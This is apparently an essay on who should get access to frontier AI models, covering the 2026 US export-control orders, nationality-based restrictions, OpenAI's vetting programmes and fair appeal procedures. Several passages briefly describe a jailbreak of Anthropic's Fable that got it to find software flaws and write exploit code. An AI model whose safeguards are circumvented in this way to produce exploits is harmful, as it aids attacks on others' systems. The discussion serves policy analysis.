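The objection from power is that a few people would have abilities that nobody else can check or match. Giving everyone access to the model is one answer, but outside inspection or access for several independent institutions might address much of the objection with less risk.

Inspection has begun on a small scale. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* assesses part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, saw an unpublished document as well as the public evidence. It found that Anthropic had judged the model's abilities mainly from a survey of 16 staff, because most of the relevant tests had become too easy for the model. The outside review was valuable because the company's evidence was so thin.

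But METR also relied on its own published measurements of Claude models and on impressions of Opus 4.6 from its public use. Reviewers of an internal-only model would have no evidence from public use, so they would depend more on what the company showed them. They would need to use the model themselves and see records of how the staff used it. Inspection also leaves the company with its advantage, since other people still can't use a model for strategy after a reviewer confirms that it is extremely good at it.

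Giving more institutions access would reduce the advantage itself. Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers share their most capable systems with several independent parties, so no small group has them to itself. Konwinski proposes a research commons, in which scientists from many institutions would share frontier-scale computing power and access to the best models. He rejects openness at all costs and admits that even a well-funded commons would have less money than the largest companies. It would therefore be better at checking their work than at competing with them.

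Which institutions get access matters more than how many do. Glasswing had about 200 partners, but Anthropic chose them, and most needed the model to repair their software rather than to check on Anthropic. A court, an opposition party's researchers or a university would be a better check if they were guaranteed access and the developer couldn't cut them off for criticising it. If a government chose all the institutions, it would have much the same power that people now fear companies having.

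Each additional institution that holds a copy of the weights is also another place from which someone could steal them. If ten institutions each had an independent 2% chance of a theft in a given year, the chance of at least one theft would be 18%. Hosted access avoids most of this risk, because institutions could use the full model without holding a copy. Only the few that look for hidden loyalties would need to examine the weights, and they could do so on the developer's premises, just as nuclear inspectors work on site at power plants.

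## National security and restriction by nationality

A developer's own government has more power over it than any other institution that could check it. In June 2026 the US government used that power to decide who could use the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI. It restricted access to Anthropic's models by nationality, and at first barred everyone who was not American.

### The orders of June 2026

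The government began with a voluntary scheme. The White House's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), requires several agencies to develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model". If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner gets it, and can choose those partners with the government. Under the order, nothing in this scheme authorises a compulsory licence for releasing a model.

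Ten days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, which had been on the market for three days. The rule applied to foreigners living in the United States and to Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not check which users were foreign nationals, so it switched both models off for everyone.

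Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter cited national security without giving details. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards. Amazon researchers had got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. If outsiders could use Mythos's abilities through the public model, hostile states could too. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* mentions a report, based on anonymous sources, that officials were worried about a group linked to China.

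Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and that other public models could find them. It said that if one narrow jailbreak were generally enough to withdraw a model, nearly all new releases would stop. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tested could produce the same attack code, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If so, the order protected nobody from that code, since a Chinese attacker could have got it from a Chinese model. Anthropic was defending its own product, but it says that the Commerce Department's testing centre also found Fable's safeguards extraordinarily strong.

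On 26 June Lutnick exempted selected partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The exemption covered roughly 100 companies and federal agencies, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. Fable remained unavailable, so Mythos 5 came back first even though it had fewer safeguards. This makes sense if the government trusted the partners more than it trusted Fable's filters.

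Lutnick withdrew the whole order on 30 June. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and fix them, help develop standards for future models, and report malicious activity to the government. Fable became available again the next day with a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but also flagged harmless coding requests more often.

### Doubts about the legal basis

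The letter relied on two legal grounds, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One was a 2018 law that lets the department control emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a rule against exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

Neither ground fits the order well. The second concerns particular countries, yet the order covered every foreigner. The department had also never treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. In three published opinions between 2009 and 2014, it had said using software over the internet is not an export if no code or technology is transferred. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests the department did not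 already have it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department often sends companies private letters of this kind, but usually about specific buyers. The law may also explain why the government restricted access by nationality. Export controls gave officials a quick way to restrict foreigners, but no way to stop an American criminal from using the same jailbreak.

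Some people suspected the order was revenge, because Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Department of War. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, who could not tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about security. He called it "cartoonish" for a government willing to sell advanced chips to China to ban Britain from using the best American models. The restrictions on OpenAI two weeks later suggest that officials were worried about more than one company, although OpenAI received a request rather than an order like Anthropic's.

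### Approval customer by customer

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to the public on 26 June, but at the government's request it offered the model to about 20 organisations instead. Quartz (2026) reports that Sam Altman told employees the government was approving access "customer by customer". OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that this arrangement should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including cyber defenders and partners abroad. The company complied because it thought this was the quickest way to a general release, which followed on 9 July after more government testing.

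Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given the release a "green light". A White House official denied this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies decide for themselves when to release a model.

The official was right about the executive order. But OpenAI had just seen Anthropic lose its two best models overnight, so it had reason to fear what would happen if it refused. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that this makes the scheme voluntary in name only. It accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate but objects to the secrecy, under which a president could give his own party's campaign early access to a model and deny it to the other party. There is no evidence that anyone has done this. Still, a government should have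 as strong a justification for making a request that a company can't safely refuse as it needs for forbidding a sale.

In July, CNBC reported that Anthropic and OpenAI now needed government approval for the lists of partners who get their security models (Constantin, 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*). The White House again said taking part was voluntary. Officials finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. Fortune (2026) reports that the public doesn't know which models it covers, what its thresholds are or who the trusted partners are. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) adds that it was unclear whether any foreign government could be a trusted partner.

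As far as the public can tell, these arrangements still apply to new American models in December 2026. The ban on foreign users has been withdrawn and no public order has replaced it, but the withdrawal did not settle whether the Commerce Department had the power to impose the ban.

A newer rule restricts chips instead of models. Since 19 November, data centres abroad have needed a US licence for advanced chips if they provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is in one of those countries. Because the rule depends on where a company has its headquarters, it does not affect a Chinese engineer at a French firm.

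### Duties to citizens and the danger of arming enemies

Most people think a government may do more for its own citizens than for foreigners. It pays their pensions and evacuates them from wars abroad, and they obey its laws and pay its taxes. In 1988 the philosopher Robert Goodin gave a more impartial explanation, arguing that everyone deserves protection but that people are better protected if each has a particular state responsible for them, much as a hospital assigns each patient to a doctor.

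An argument for the June order could run as follows.

1. A government has a special duty to protect its own citizens.
2. Hostile states could use a frontier model to attack those citizens.
3. Keeping the model from people who work for hostile states would make such attacks less likely.
4. The government can't quickly tell which foreigners those are.
5. So it may keep the model from all foreigners.

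The 2025 attacks with Claude Code, which Anthropic blames on a group sponsored by the Chinese state, support the second premise.

But a special duty to some people is a better justification for helping them than for stopping others from getting help. A father may pay for his daughter's piano lessons and nobody else's, but he may not stop the teacher from taking other pupils so that his daughter will win a competition. The June order was more like stopping the teacher, because the government prevented Anthropic from selling to foreigners when it wanted to. A wish to give Americans an advantage over Britons would not justify the order.

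Preventing an attack is a much better reason. The father may stop a shop from selling a knife to a man who has threatened his daughter. But this reason covers only dangerous people, and the step from the fourth premise to the conclusion extends it to everyone else with a foreign passport. That is especially hard to defend on Goodin's view, because the duty to compatriots comes from a duty to everybody. Other states still owe something to a foreigner whose own state can't protect her.

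### Nationality as a proxy for risk

A proxy is an easily observed feature used in place of one that is hard to observe. Insurers use a driver's age as a proxy for recklessness, which they can't measure directly. Nationality might be a reasonable proxy for dangerousness if foreigners are more likely to be dangerous and a government has to act within hours.

In the earlier example, a model has 10 million users, 10 of them malicious, and access adds $100 million of expected damage for each malicious user. Suppose that 6 million users are foreign, including 8 of the malicious ones, and that 1 million of these foreigners, including 6 of the malicious ones, come from hostile countries. A foreign user is about 2.7 times as likely as an American user to be malicious, but only one in 750,000 foreign users is malicious.

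| Rule | Malicious users stopped | Harmless people excluded | Pays if access is worth less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude all foreigners | 8 | 6 million | $133 each |
| Exclude users from hostile countries | 6 | 1 million | $600 each |
| Vet everyone | 8 | 500,000 | $1,600 each |

Vetting stops as many attackers as excluding all foreigners and turns away a twelfth as many harmless people. A nationality rule also does much better if it exempts friendly countries. Extending a ban from hostile countries to all foreigners stops two more attackers but excludes 5 million more people, which is worthwhile only if each of them values access at less than $40.

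These figures also overstate how well the nationality rules would work, because they don't account for people lying about their nationality. A foreign intelligence agency can buy stolen American identities or set up a company in Delaware. If half of the foreign attackers did so, excluding all foreigners would stop only four of them, mostly amateurs, and the intelligence agencies would still get access.

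Nationality is harder to check than location. A provider can guess where a user is from their internet connection, but users can easily disguise this, and it wouldn't show that someone in Chicago is a Canadian citizen. To check nationality properly, the provider would have to inspect every user's passport. With little extra effort, it could also ask who they work for and what they want the model for.

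The best defence of the June order is that it was an emergency measure. If officials believed on 12 June that anyone could unlock Mythos through Fable, they had no time to vet 10 million people. But in that case the consistent response was to suspend the jailbroken model for everyone, since an American ransomware gang could have used the same trick. The order led to a full suspension only because Anthropic could not carry it out as written. An emergency also would not justify including Anthropic's foreign engineers, some of whom could presumably have helped to repair the safeguards. Lutnick's second letter corrected this two weeks later by exempting foreign employees of organisations the government trusted.

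### Exclusion for something nobody chose

People don't choose where they are born, and most never get a realistic chance to change their citizenship. The philosopher Joseph Carens has compared citizenship in a rich democracy to a feudal privilege, because people inherit it and it greatly improves their prospects. A rule that gives Americans the best models and everyone else the second best adds to that privilege.

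Restrictions based on an unchosen trait can be fair. Nobody chooses to be 13, but age limits can be justified because age is directly connected to the judgement that children lack, and everyone outgrows the restriction. Nationality is harder to justify as a criterion because it has only a weak statistical connection to espionage, and a Kenyan nurse can do nothing to change hers. People have more control over restrictions based on conduct or purpose, since they can avoid losing an account for writing malware, or return with better evidence after failing a check on their purpose.

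Restricting by nationality can also make researchers leave the country. According to Kahn's article, Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, warned that the June order would persuade many Chinese-born researchers at American laboratories to return to China. The order lasted 18 days and may not have had that effect, but a permanent one would give those researchers a strong reason to work for a company that let them use its best model.

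### Two hospitals with the same software

Suppose a hospital in Accra and one in rural Nebraska keep their patients' records in the same program. A criminal who finds a flaw in it could lock up both hospitals' records. Under the executive order of 2 June, American agencies are supposed to help rural hospitals get security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. The hospital in Accra has no such help and probably has less money. It also could not have bought access to Fable under the order of 12 June.

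Shutting out the Accra team also harms the hospital in Nebraska. Suppose each team, using a frontier model, has a 10% chance of finding the flaw before criminals do, and the program's maker repairs it for all customers once it is found. If both teams search independently, the chance that at least one finds it in time is 19%. If only the American team can search, the chance falls to 10%, for patients in both places. A government that cared only about its own citizens would therefore have some reason to give the Ghanaian team access.

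The Accra hospital loses more than Nebraska does because some of its weaknesses are specific to it. It may run an old version of the program or have a badly configured server, and nobody in Nebraska will look for those problems.

Under a rule based on conduct, both teams would get access, and either would lose it if it started attacking other people's networks. This rule is easy to administer and treats the teams alike, but it takes effect only after someone has misused the model. Under a rule based on verified purpose, each team would have to show that it works for the hospital and would be allowed to test only the hospital's systems. Verification takes staff time, and a small hospital may struggle to produce the documents. But it would exclude an American extortionist who doesn't work for a hospital, whom a nationality rule would admit.

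The government could object that the Accra team might carelessly let a criminal steal its login. This is a fair worry, since one stolen account could give the criminal access to everything Mythos can do, but it applies just as much to an understaffed hospital in Nebraska. The provider could ask both to use physical security keys and could limit each account to scanning approved software. If either failed to meet these conditions, the provider could reasonably refuse it access, wherever it was.

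A user's ties to a foreign government can still matter under such a rule. A provider has good grounds to refuse a Chinese army laboratory, because its owner and purpose make it dangerous. Those grounds don't apply to a Chinese doctor working in Accra.

### Europe's wait for Mythos

European defenders have had trouble getting access even when no order excluded them. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, wanted to test Mythos after Anthropic announced it in April. The Next Web reports that the European Commission and Anthropic held four or five meetings without much progress, and that Commission officials then flew to San Francisco to press their case. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, OpenAI was meanwhile giving the EU access to a new model. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier pointed out that the EU's AI Office would be able to enforce its demands from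 August.

Agence Europe reported that by June Anthropic had offered ENISA access and the two were discussing how to keep it secure. The export-control order followed. American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 first, and on 30 June Anthropic was still working with the government to restore it for more partners, including the foreign ones it had admitted to Glasswing.

The Commission confirmed on 10 September that ENISA was testing Mythos 5. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* contrasts the five months it took ENISA to get Mythos with the week or so it took to get OpenAI's Astra. The contrast is a little unfair to Anthropic, because ENISA already had an arrangement with OpenAI for earlier models. But OpenAI itself rated Astra Critical for cyber risk, so danger alone doesn't explain the five-month delay.

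ENISA also got an outdated model. Anthropic had released version 5.1 on 1 September, and BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the agency did not have access to it. An agency that is always one version behind can still find many flaws, but it can't tell European power companies what attackers with the newest model might do.

Nationality was only part of the cause here. Anthropic had been slow to reach terms with ENISA before the Commerce Department acted, and some of that delay came from reasonable questions about security. The June order raised a different worry, which BDM describes as the fear of an American "kill switch". A European hospital can negotiate with a slow or expensive supplier, but it can't plan around a foreign government that might cut off its supply without warning.

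### The pull of Chinese open models

*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that such restrictions will push other countries towards building their own models or relying on open ones, many of them Chinese. It notes that Alibaba's Qwen is the most downloaded family of models on Hugging Face, that Singapore's national AI programme builds on Qwen, and that Huawei markets DeepSeek's models to customers in Africa and Latin America. In Britain, a group of companies including BAE Systems has announced plans for a "fully sovereign" frontier model.

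These examples are weaker evidence than they look, because governments already had reasons before June to want their own models or open ones, such as price, local languages and control over their data. Chile's president announced a Latin American model in February, four months before the order. RUSI's argument about incentives is more convincing. Nobody can switch off a model that a hospital has downloaded, so the June order made open weights more attractive even to people who prefer Claude.

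The US government could accept this drawback if the restriction kept a dangerous ability from its enemies for long enough. The best open models are six or seven months behind in cybersecurity, so a restriction could usually delay enemies by about that long at most, and by less if spies got access under false names. Kahn quotes a security researcher, Peter Girnus, who points out that American attempts to restrict encryption exports in the 1990s mostly failed too.

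The government would also lose information if foreign users left. While the team in Accra uses Claude, Anthropic can see if someone has taken over the team's account, and it has promised to tell the government about serious misuse. If the team switches to a downloaded copy of Qwen, neither Anthropic nor the government will see how the model is used. They also won't see what criminals do with the same download, even though a ban on foreigners was supposed to stop those criminals.

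## Fair procedures for deciding who gets access

A provider that grants access based on people's purpose instead of their nationality has to decide whose stated purpose to believe, and it will sometimes be wrong. A justified rule can still lead to unfair refusals.

### How a good rule can wrong someone

Suppose a provider has good reason to restrict a hacking model to security professionals, but rejects a qualified professional because it has confused her with a fraudster of the same name. Unless the provider tells her the reason, she can't correct the mistake and remains without access, and the provider never learns that its checks mix people up.

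Even when the provider has made no mistake, it is asking her to give up something useful for other people's safety, and she can reasonably expect to hear why. If the criteria are secret, she can't find out that a letter from a client would have been enough. If nobody can review the decision, a provider could refuse its critics or competitors and give security as the reason. Verma accepted that vetting may be legitimate but also demanded due process.

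The June export-control order failed this standard, whatever its aim, because the government's letter gave Anthropic no details to respond to. Stanford security expert Alex Stamos said that "pretty much nobody" in the industry believed the action had a factual basis (quoted in O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*).

Some refusals of access don't require a hearing. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the US Supreme Court held that the procedure a government owes someone depends on what the person stands to lose, how much a further safeguard would reduce mistakes, and the burden it would place on the government. Eldridge had lost his disability benefits without a hearing, and the Court found this acceptable because he could have one afterwards. By the same reasoning, a provider may suspend an account immediately if it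 suspects an attack, as long as someone then reviews the case.

### The four steps of proportionality

Constitutional courts in Germany, Canada and many other countries use a four-part proportionality test to judge limits on rights, and human-rights courts use versions of it. A restriction must pass all four parts.

1. Legitimate aim: does the restriction serve a purpose important enough to limit people's rights?
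2. Suitability: does it help to achieve that purpose?
3. Necessity: would a measure that restricts people less achieve the purpose just as well?
4. Balance: is the gain worth what the restriction costs the people it affects?

In *R v Oakes* (1986), the leading Canadian case, the Supreme Court of Canada struck down a law that presumed anyone caught with illegal drugs was a dealer unless he could prove otherwise. The court accepted that fighting the drug trade was important enough to justify limiting a right. But it found that having a small amount of a drug is poor evidence of dealing, so the presumption had no rational connection with that aim. A provider that treats everyone who asks about software flaws as an attacker would be making a similar presumption.

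This test differs from weighing benefits against harms mainly because it requires a restriction to be necessary. A restriction that does ten times as much good as harm still fails if a milder one would prevent the same attacks.

The test legally binds governments, not companies. But OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes the company as "focused on providing proportional safeguards and access", so it seems fair to judge its programme by the same test.

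### Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February 2026. Defenders and attackers can make the same request, as OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) points out, so the company also checks the person making it.

In April OpenAI expanded the pilot to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) says the company wanted to "avoid arbitrarily deciding who gets access" and planned to use objective criteria, identity checks and more automation to do so. Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at the company, told reporters that no one should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*.

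OpenAI now calls the programme Daybreak. It has two tiers above ordinary use, Blue and Red.

| | Ordinary use | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | No application needed | Individuals and organisations | Organisations only |
| Typical work | Reviewing and patching code | Analysing malware, responding to break-ins | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits |
| General models that refuse less | None | GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and some older models | The same, plus newer models such as GPT-6.2 Astra |
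| Special cyber models | None | None | GPT-5.6 Cyber, and GPT-6 Cyber after separate approval |

Individual applicants must be at least 18, pay for an eligible plan, prove their identity and protect their account with a physical security key. OpenAI then considers the risks, the intended use and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". The last criterion is hardly objective, and it favours people who already protect large numbers of others, which is hard to reconcile with Matin's remark. Approved users may test only systems they own or have permission to test.

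OpenAI demonstrated the access levels in May with a known flaw in React, a widely used tool for building websites. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refused to write a working exploit. The version for approved users wrote one and tried it on a test server, but declined to run it against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, the most permissive model at the time, built a tool to do that. The company says its safeguards still block help with stealing passwords or deploying malware.

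In an internal OpenAI test, GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95% of advanced security requests, while the standard GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5%, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak Cybersecurity Programme, Launches More Permissive GPT-5.6-Cyber Model*.

An independent researcher who passes every check still faces the ordinary safeguards on OpenAI's newest models, because only Red lifts them. OpenAI says it is working on reducing Astra's refusals for Blue users too, but gives no date.

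### A refusal after a successful identity check

A security researcher wrote the post *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success* on OpenAI's user forum. The researcher works for a large company but applied as an individual, for personal research. The researcher passed the identity check by Persona, an outside firm, but OpenAI's system then reported that it could not verify the researcher's identity or that the account was ineligible. Support staff replied that they could not override or explain the result, and that the programme did not support "retries or appeals". Anthropic had instantly approved the same person for its programme. A colleague on the same team got OpenAI's approval after trying several devices.

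Only the researcher's side is public, so OpenAI may have had a good reason it did not disclose. The case is still useful for the proportionality test.

The aim is easy to accept, since OpenAI wants to stop people from breaking into other people's computers.

The policy is also suitable, because the checks only have to prevent some misuse. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* acknowledges that they "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse". However, a refusal caused by a software fault prevents no misuse. The colleague's experience with different devices suggests such a fault, so the individual refusal may fail this step even though the policy passes it.

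The refusal is weakest on necessity. Having an employee compare the application with Persona's result would probably have kept out an impostor just as well, and might have let in an honest researcher. Human review costs money, but OpenAI could charge a small fee for it. OpenAI could also have considered Anthropic's approval, although if every company relied on the others' checks, an impostor who fooled one would get into all of them.

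As for balance, the researcher lost access to a less restrictive version of some models but could still use Claude, so the loss was moderate. If the refusal was a mistake, the public gained nothing from it and may have lost some bug reports. If OpenAI had evidence of criminal activity, the refusal was clearly worth it. Because only OpenAI knows which is true, there is good reason to have somebody else check.

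So the general policy passes, but a refusal that nobody will re-examine probably fails the necessity test. OpenAI has since relaxed the rule slightly by letting people resubmit their documents if the system offers another attempt, but support staff still can't override a decision or give details of the checks behind it.

Excluding individuals from Red needs a separate defence. OpenAI could say that a person who works alone has no colleagues who might notice misuse. A less strict rule would admit individuals whom a client or software maker has authorised to test its systems. OpenAI says some individuals may have Red access "as an exception" but that individuals can't apply for it. An exception with no way to apply and no published criteria looks like the arbitrary choice the company set out to avoid.

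### GPT-Rosalind

OpenAI's biology programme is stricter. *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) announced a model for biology and drug discovery on 16 April, available at first only to approved business customers in the United States. Eligible organisations elsewhere have been able to apply since 11 September.

An applicant organisation must be doing legitimate research with a clear public benefit. According to OpenAI's *Request access*, it also needs a process for reporting misconduct, controls against misuse by its own staff and a named person responsible for safety. The person who applies must pass a government identity check. Access again has two tiers. Discovery is more strictly monitored and covers everyday work such as reviewing literature and planning experiments, while Research includes the newer GPT-6 Rosalind for work at the frontier of biology.

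OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes no way for individuals to get access. Leaving them out is easier to defend in biology than in cybersecurity, partly because the worst possible harm is greater. Most biologists also need a laboratory, which usually belongs to an institution that already supervises them, while many good security researchers work alone with a laptop.

Geography is harder to defend as a criterion. In April the Digital Rights Foundation's *Restricted Access to Advanced AI Models Raises Governance and Equity Concerns* (2026) asked who defines a "legitimate" user and what would happen to researchers outside Western institutions. Opening the programme to other countries partly addressed these concerns. But the plan for academic laboratories is open only to American universities, so a university laboratory in Nairobi would have to apply under a business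 agreement. If a Kenyan laboratory has the same safeguards as one in Ohio, this limit fails the suitability test because it does not improve safety. OpenAI may have other reasons for it, such as the cost of checking institutions abroad.

A third programme gives biologists fewer refusals on OpenAI's ordinary models. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* allows the company to suspend or end access "in its sole discretion", without a refund. OpenAI needs to be able to act immediately if someone is using a model to design a virus. But the clause doesn't require it to give reasons or review the decision later, and adding those duties would not slow an emergency suspension.

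### Refusals, waiting times and privacy

OpenAI's guidance on Daybreak gives no refusal rate or maximum waiting time. It says only that the identity check may be quick and that the rest depends on a broader review. Most of the public evidence is complaints, which can show that a problem exists but not how common it is.

In *Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification*, one user describes losing access in July because a paid plan had lapsed. After the user resubscribed, the system neither approved nor clearly refused the new application. Alenezi, who earns money from bug bounties, reports in *Issue with ID/Passport Verification for TAC* that the identity check kept failing and restarting. Another person in that discussion had trouble on Windows and Android but not on an Apple device.

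OpenAI has admitted that an error in its verification process led it to remove some individuals from Blue. It apologised and invited them to reapply, but did not guarantee approval. Checking these people again may have been sensible if the error had let in some who did not qualify. But the honest ones lost access through no fault of their own, and giving them temporary access during a quick review would have been fairer.

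The rules also exclude people. Daybreak is unavailable in some regions, which OpenAI's troubleshooting guide does not name. It is closed to anyone under 18, although some people start finding software flaws as teenagers. Small hospitals and water companies may qualify but have nobody who can use the models. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) proposes reaching them through security firms. Pogorelec's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* (2026) reports on subsidised access, limited to six months, for water, electricity and local government teams. Subsidies don't help individuals who fail the identity check.

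Applicants also give up some privacy, and collections of identity documents attract thieves. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said hackers might have obtained photographs of about 70,000 users' identity documents from a company that handled its customer support. Users had sent the photographs to appeal decisions about their age, so an appeal process can create a privacy risk.

Security researchers risk exposing more than their passport details when they apply for and use restricted models. OpenAI warned in April that it might limit the option to keep no record of requests for users of its more permissive models. Those records could include unpatched flaws and how to exploit them. Someone investigating a government's spyware may also prefer not to give their name to any company. An outside checker could reduce the risk by confirming to the provider that an applicant meets the criteria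 without passing on the documents, but the provider would still need usage records to catch attackers.

### Who should decide

Toh and Jain consider three ways to assign AI systems to access tiers. Developers can do it themselves, which is fast but lacks independent checks. Regulators can set legal thresholds, which have more authority but are imprecise and slow to change. Toh and Jain prefer independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, that would certify each system against published tests.

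One proposal would create three tiers of access. The first, for learning, would have open weights, the second would be for research and development, and the third would be for frontier systems, which only vetted organisations could use, and only for approved purposes. Assessors would score each system from 1 to 3 on its capability, its autonomy, the danger of the field it works in, and its intended use and safety record. The highest score would determine the tier, so a system that scored 3 for autonomy and 1 or 2 on everything else would go into the frontier tier.

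This rule is cautious, but it makes systems more likely to be placed in too high a tier. If a system deserves a 2 on all four measures, and assessors have an independent 10% chance of wrongly giving it a 3 on each, it has a 34% chance (1 − 0.9⁴) of ending up in the frontier tier. Developers would therefore need a way to challenge a score. The proposal also mainly covers how to classify systems, so it would not help a researcher whom a provider has wrongly failed to vet.

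Developers know their models best and can decide on access within minutes. But they may gain from refusing competitors, and they tend to get more blame for an attack than for a thousand mistaken refusals. Governments answer to voters and have intelligence that companies lack. But they may favour their own agencies and allies. They may also keep their criteria private, as the US government did when it approved OpenAI's customers in June.

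A professional body could vouch for individuals, as medical regulators do for doctors. A researcher would prove their competence once, and every provider could rely on the result. The body could also discipline people who misused a model. But established members gain from keeping newcomers out, and exams and fees would exclude some self-taught people. In Britain, a doctor struck off by a tribunal can appeal to the High Court, and a body that controlled access to AI would need a similar check.

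Courts are independent and give public reasons, but they are too slow and expensive to handle thousands of applications for access to a model. They are better suited to deciding whether a government may take a whole model off the market. Europe and a recent American proposal would involve them at different stages.

Since 2 August the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale in the EU and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026). A company can go to the EU's courts, but usually only after the Commission has decided. In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in the US Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic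 risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

This standard is very demanding. Suppose experts agreed that a model had a 5% chance of causing a pandemic within two years. That would be an enormous risk, but a judge could reasonably find that it wasn't imminent. The government would also need evidence that is mostly held by the company. On the other hand, the June order would probably have failed the test, since Anthropic reported that several other models could write the same attack code. A high standard makes sense for a ban that takes a tool away from millions of people, but it would be excessive for a narrow filter on requests about viruses.

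It also matters whether a court rules before or after a restriction takes effect. If the court takes two months to decide, a dangerous model may stay on sale for that long under Anthropic's draft, whereas the Commission could keep a safe one off the market for just as long. A government could instead be allowed to suspend a model for two weeks, with the suspension ending then unless a court extended it.

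### What a fair scheme needs

In *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions*, Kembery and Reed (2024) called developers' decisions about access "ad hoc, opaque" and poorly supported by evidence. They want each company to say in advance when it would grant or withdraw a particular group's access, name who is accountable, and keep reviewing its decisions. These procedures would help groups such as hospitals or universities, but an individual also needs a way to challenge a mistake.

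At a minimum, a provider should publish its criteria, give reasons for refusals, allow appeals and set dates for reviewing its rules. The researcher on OpenAI's forum suspected they were refused because they had first applied through the route for organisations by accident. If they had been given a reason, they could have confirmed or ruled this out in a day. Someone who did not make the original decision should hear the appeal within a fixed time. Review dates would apply to the rules as well as to individual cases. If OpenAI set a review date for keeping Blue users under Astra's ordinary safeguards, it would have to lift the limit by then or explain why it still needed the limit.

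Appeals also let some attackers back in, so the value of an appeals process depends on how good the reviewers are. In the earlier example, a provider's checks stopped 8 malicious users, each of whom would have added $100 million of expected damage, and wrongly excluded 500,000 harmless people. Suppose 100,000 of the harmless people appeal, each appeal costs $50 to review, and reviewers readmit 80,000 of them. If all 8 attackers also appeal and each has a one in eight chance of succeeding, the appeals cost $105 million in review and expected damage, or about $1,300 for each harmless person readmitted. If reviewers readmit attackers one-tenth as often, the figure falls to about $190. Mediocre reviewers would be good enough for a tier that adds little to what attackers can do.

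The main objection to publishing criteria is that doing so helps people evade them. If applicants know that a provider trusts accounts more than 60 days old, criminals will open accounts and wait. Reasons for refusal can be even more useful to them, because an impostor learns from each one what to fix before trying again. Unlimited retries are also dangerous. If a false application has an independent 5% chance of success each time, someone who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI therefore had a good reason to limit retries, but not to refuse appeals, because a person who reviews an appeal can see all the earlier attempts.

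A provider can publish what applicants must prove without revealing how it catches liars. Tax authorities, for example, publish the tax rules but not the signs that lead them to audit someone. A signed authorisation from a system's owner is difficult to fake even when the requirement is public, especially if the provider phones the owner. Account age is easy to manipulate, so it is better used as a private signal for human review than as a ground for refusal.

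Sometimes the reason for refusing access is sensitive, for example when a payment card links an applicant to a criminal group under investigation. In terrorism cases, British courts have let a security-cleared lawyer, called a special advocate, see secret evidence and argue for the suspect. In 2009 the European Court of Human Rights held that detained suspects must know enough about the allegations to answer them. Losing access to a model is much less serious than being detained, so an applicant could get a shorter explanation, such as that the refusal concerns a payment and not their documents. An independent reviewer could see the rest of the evidence.
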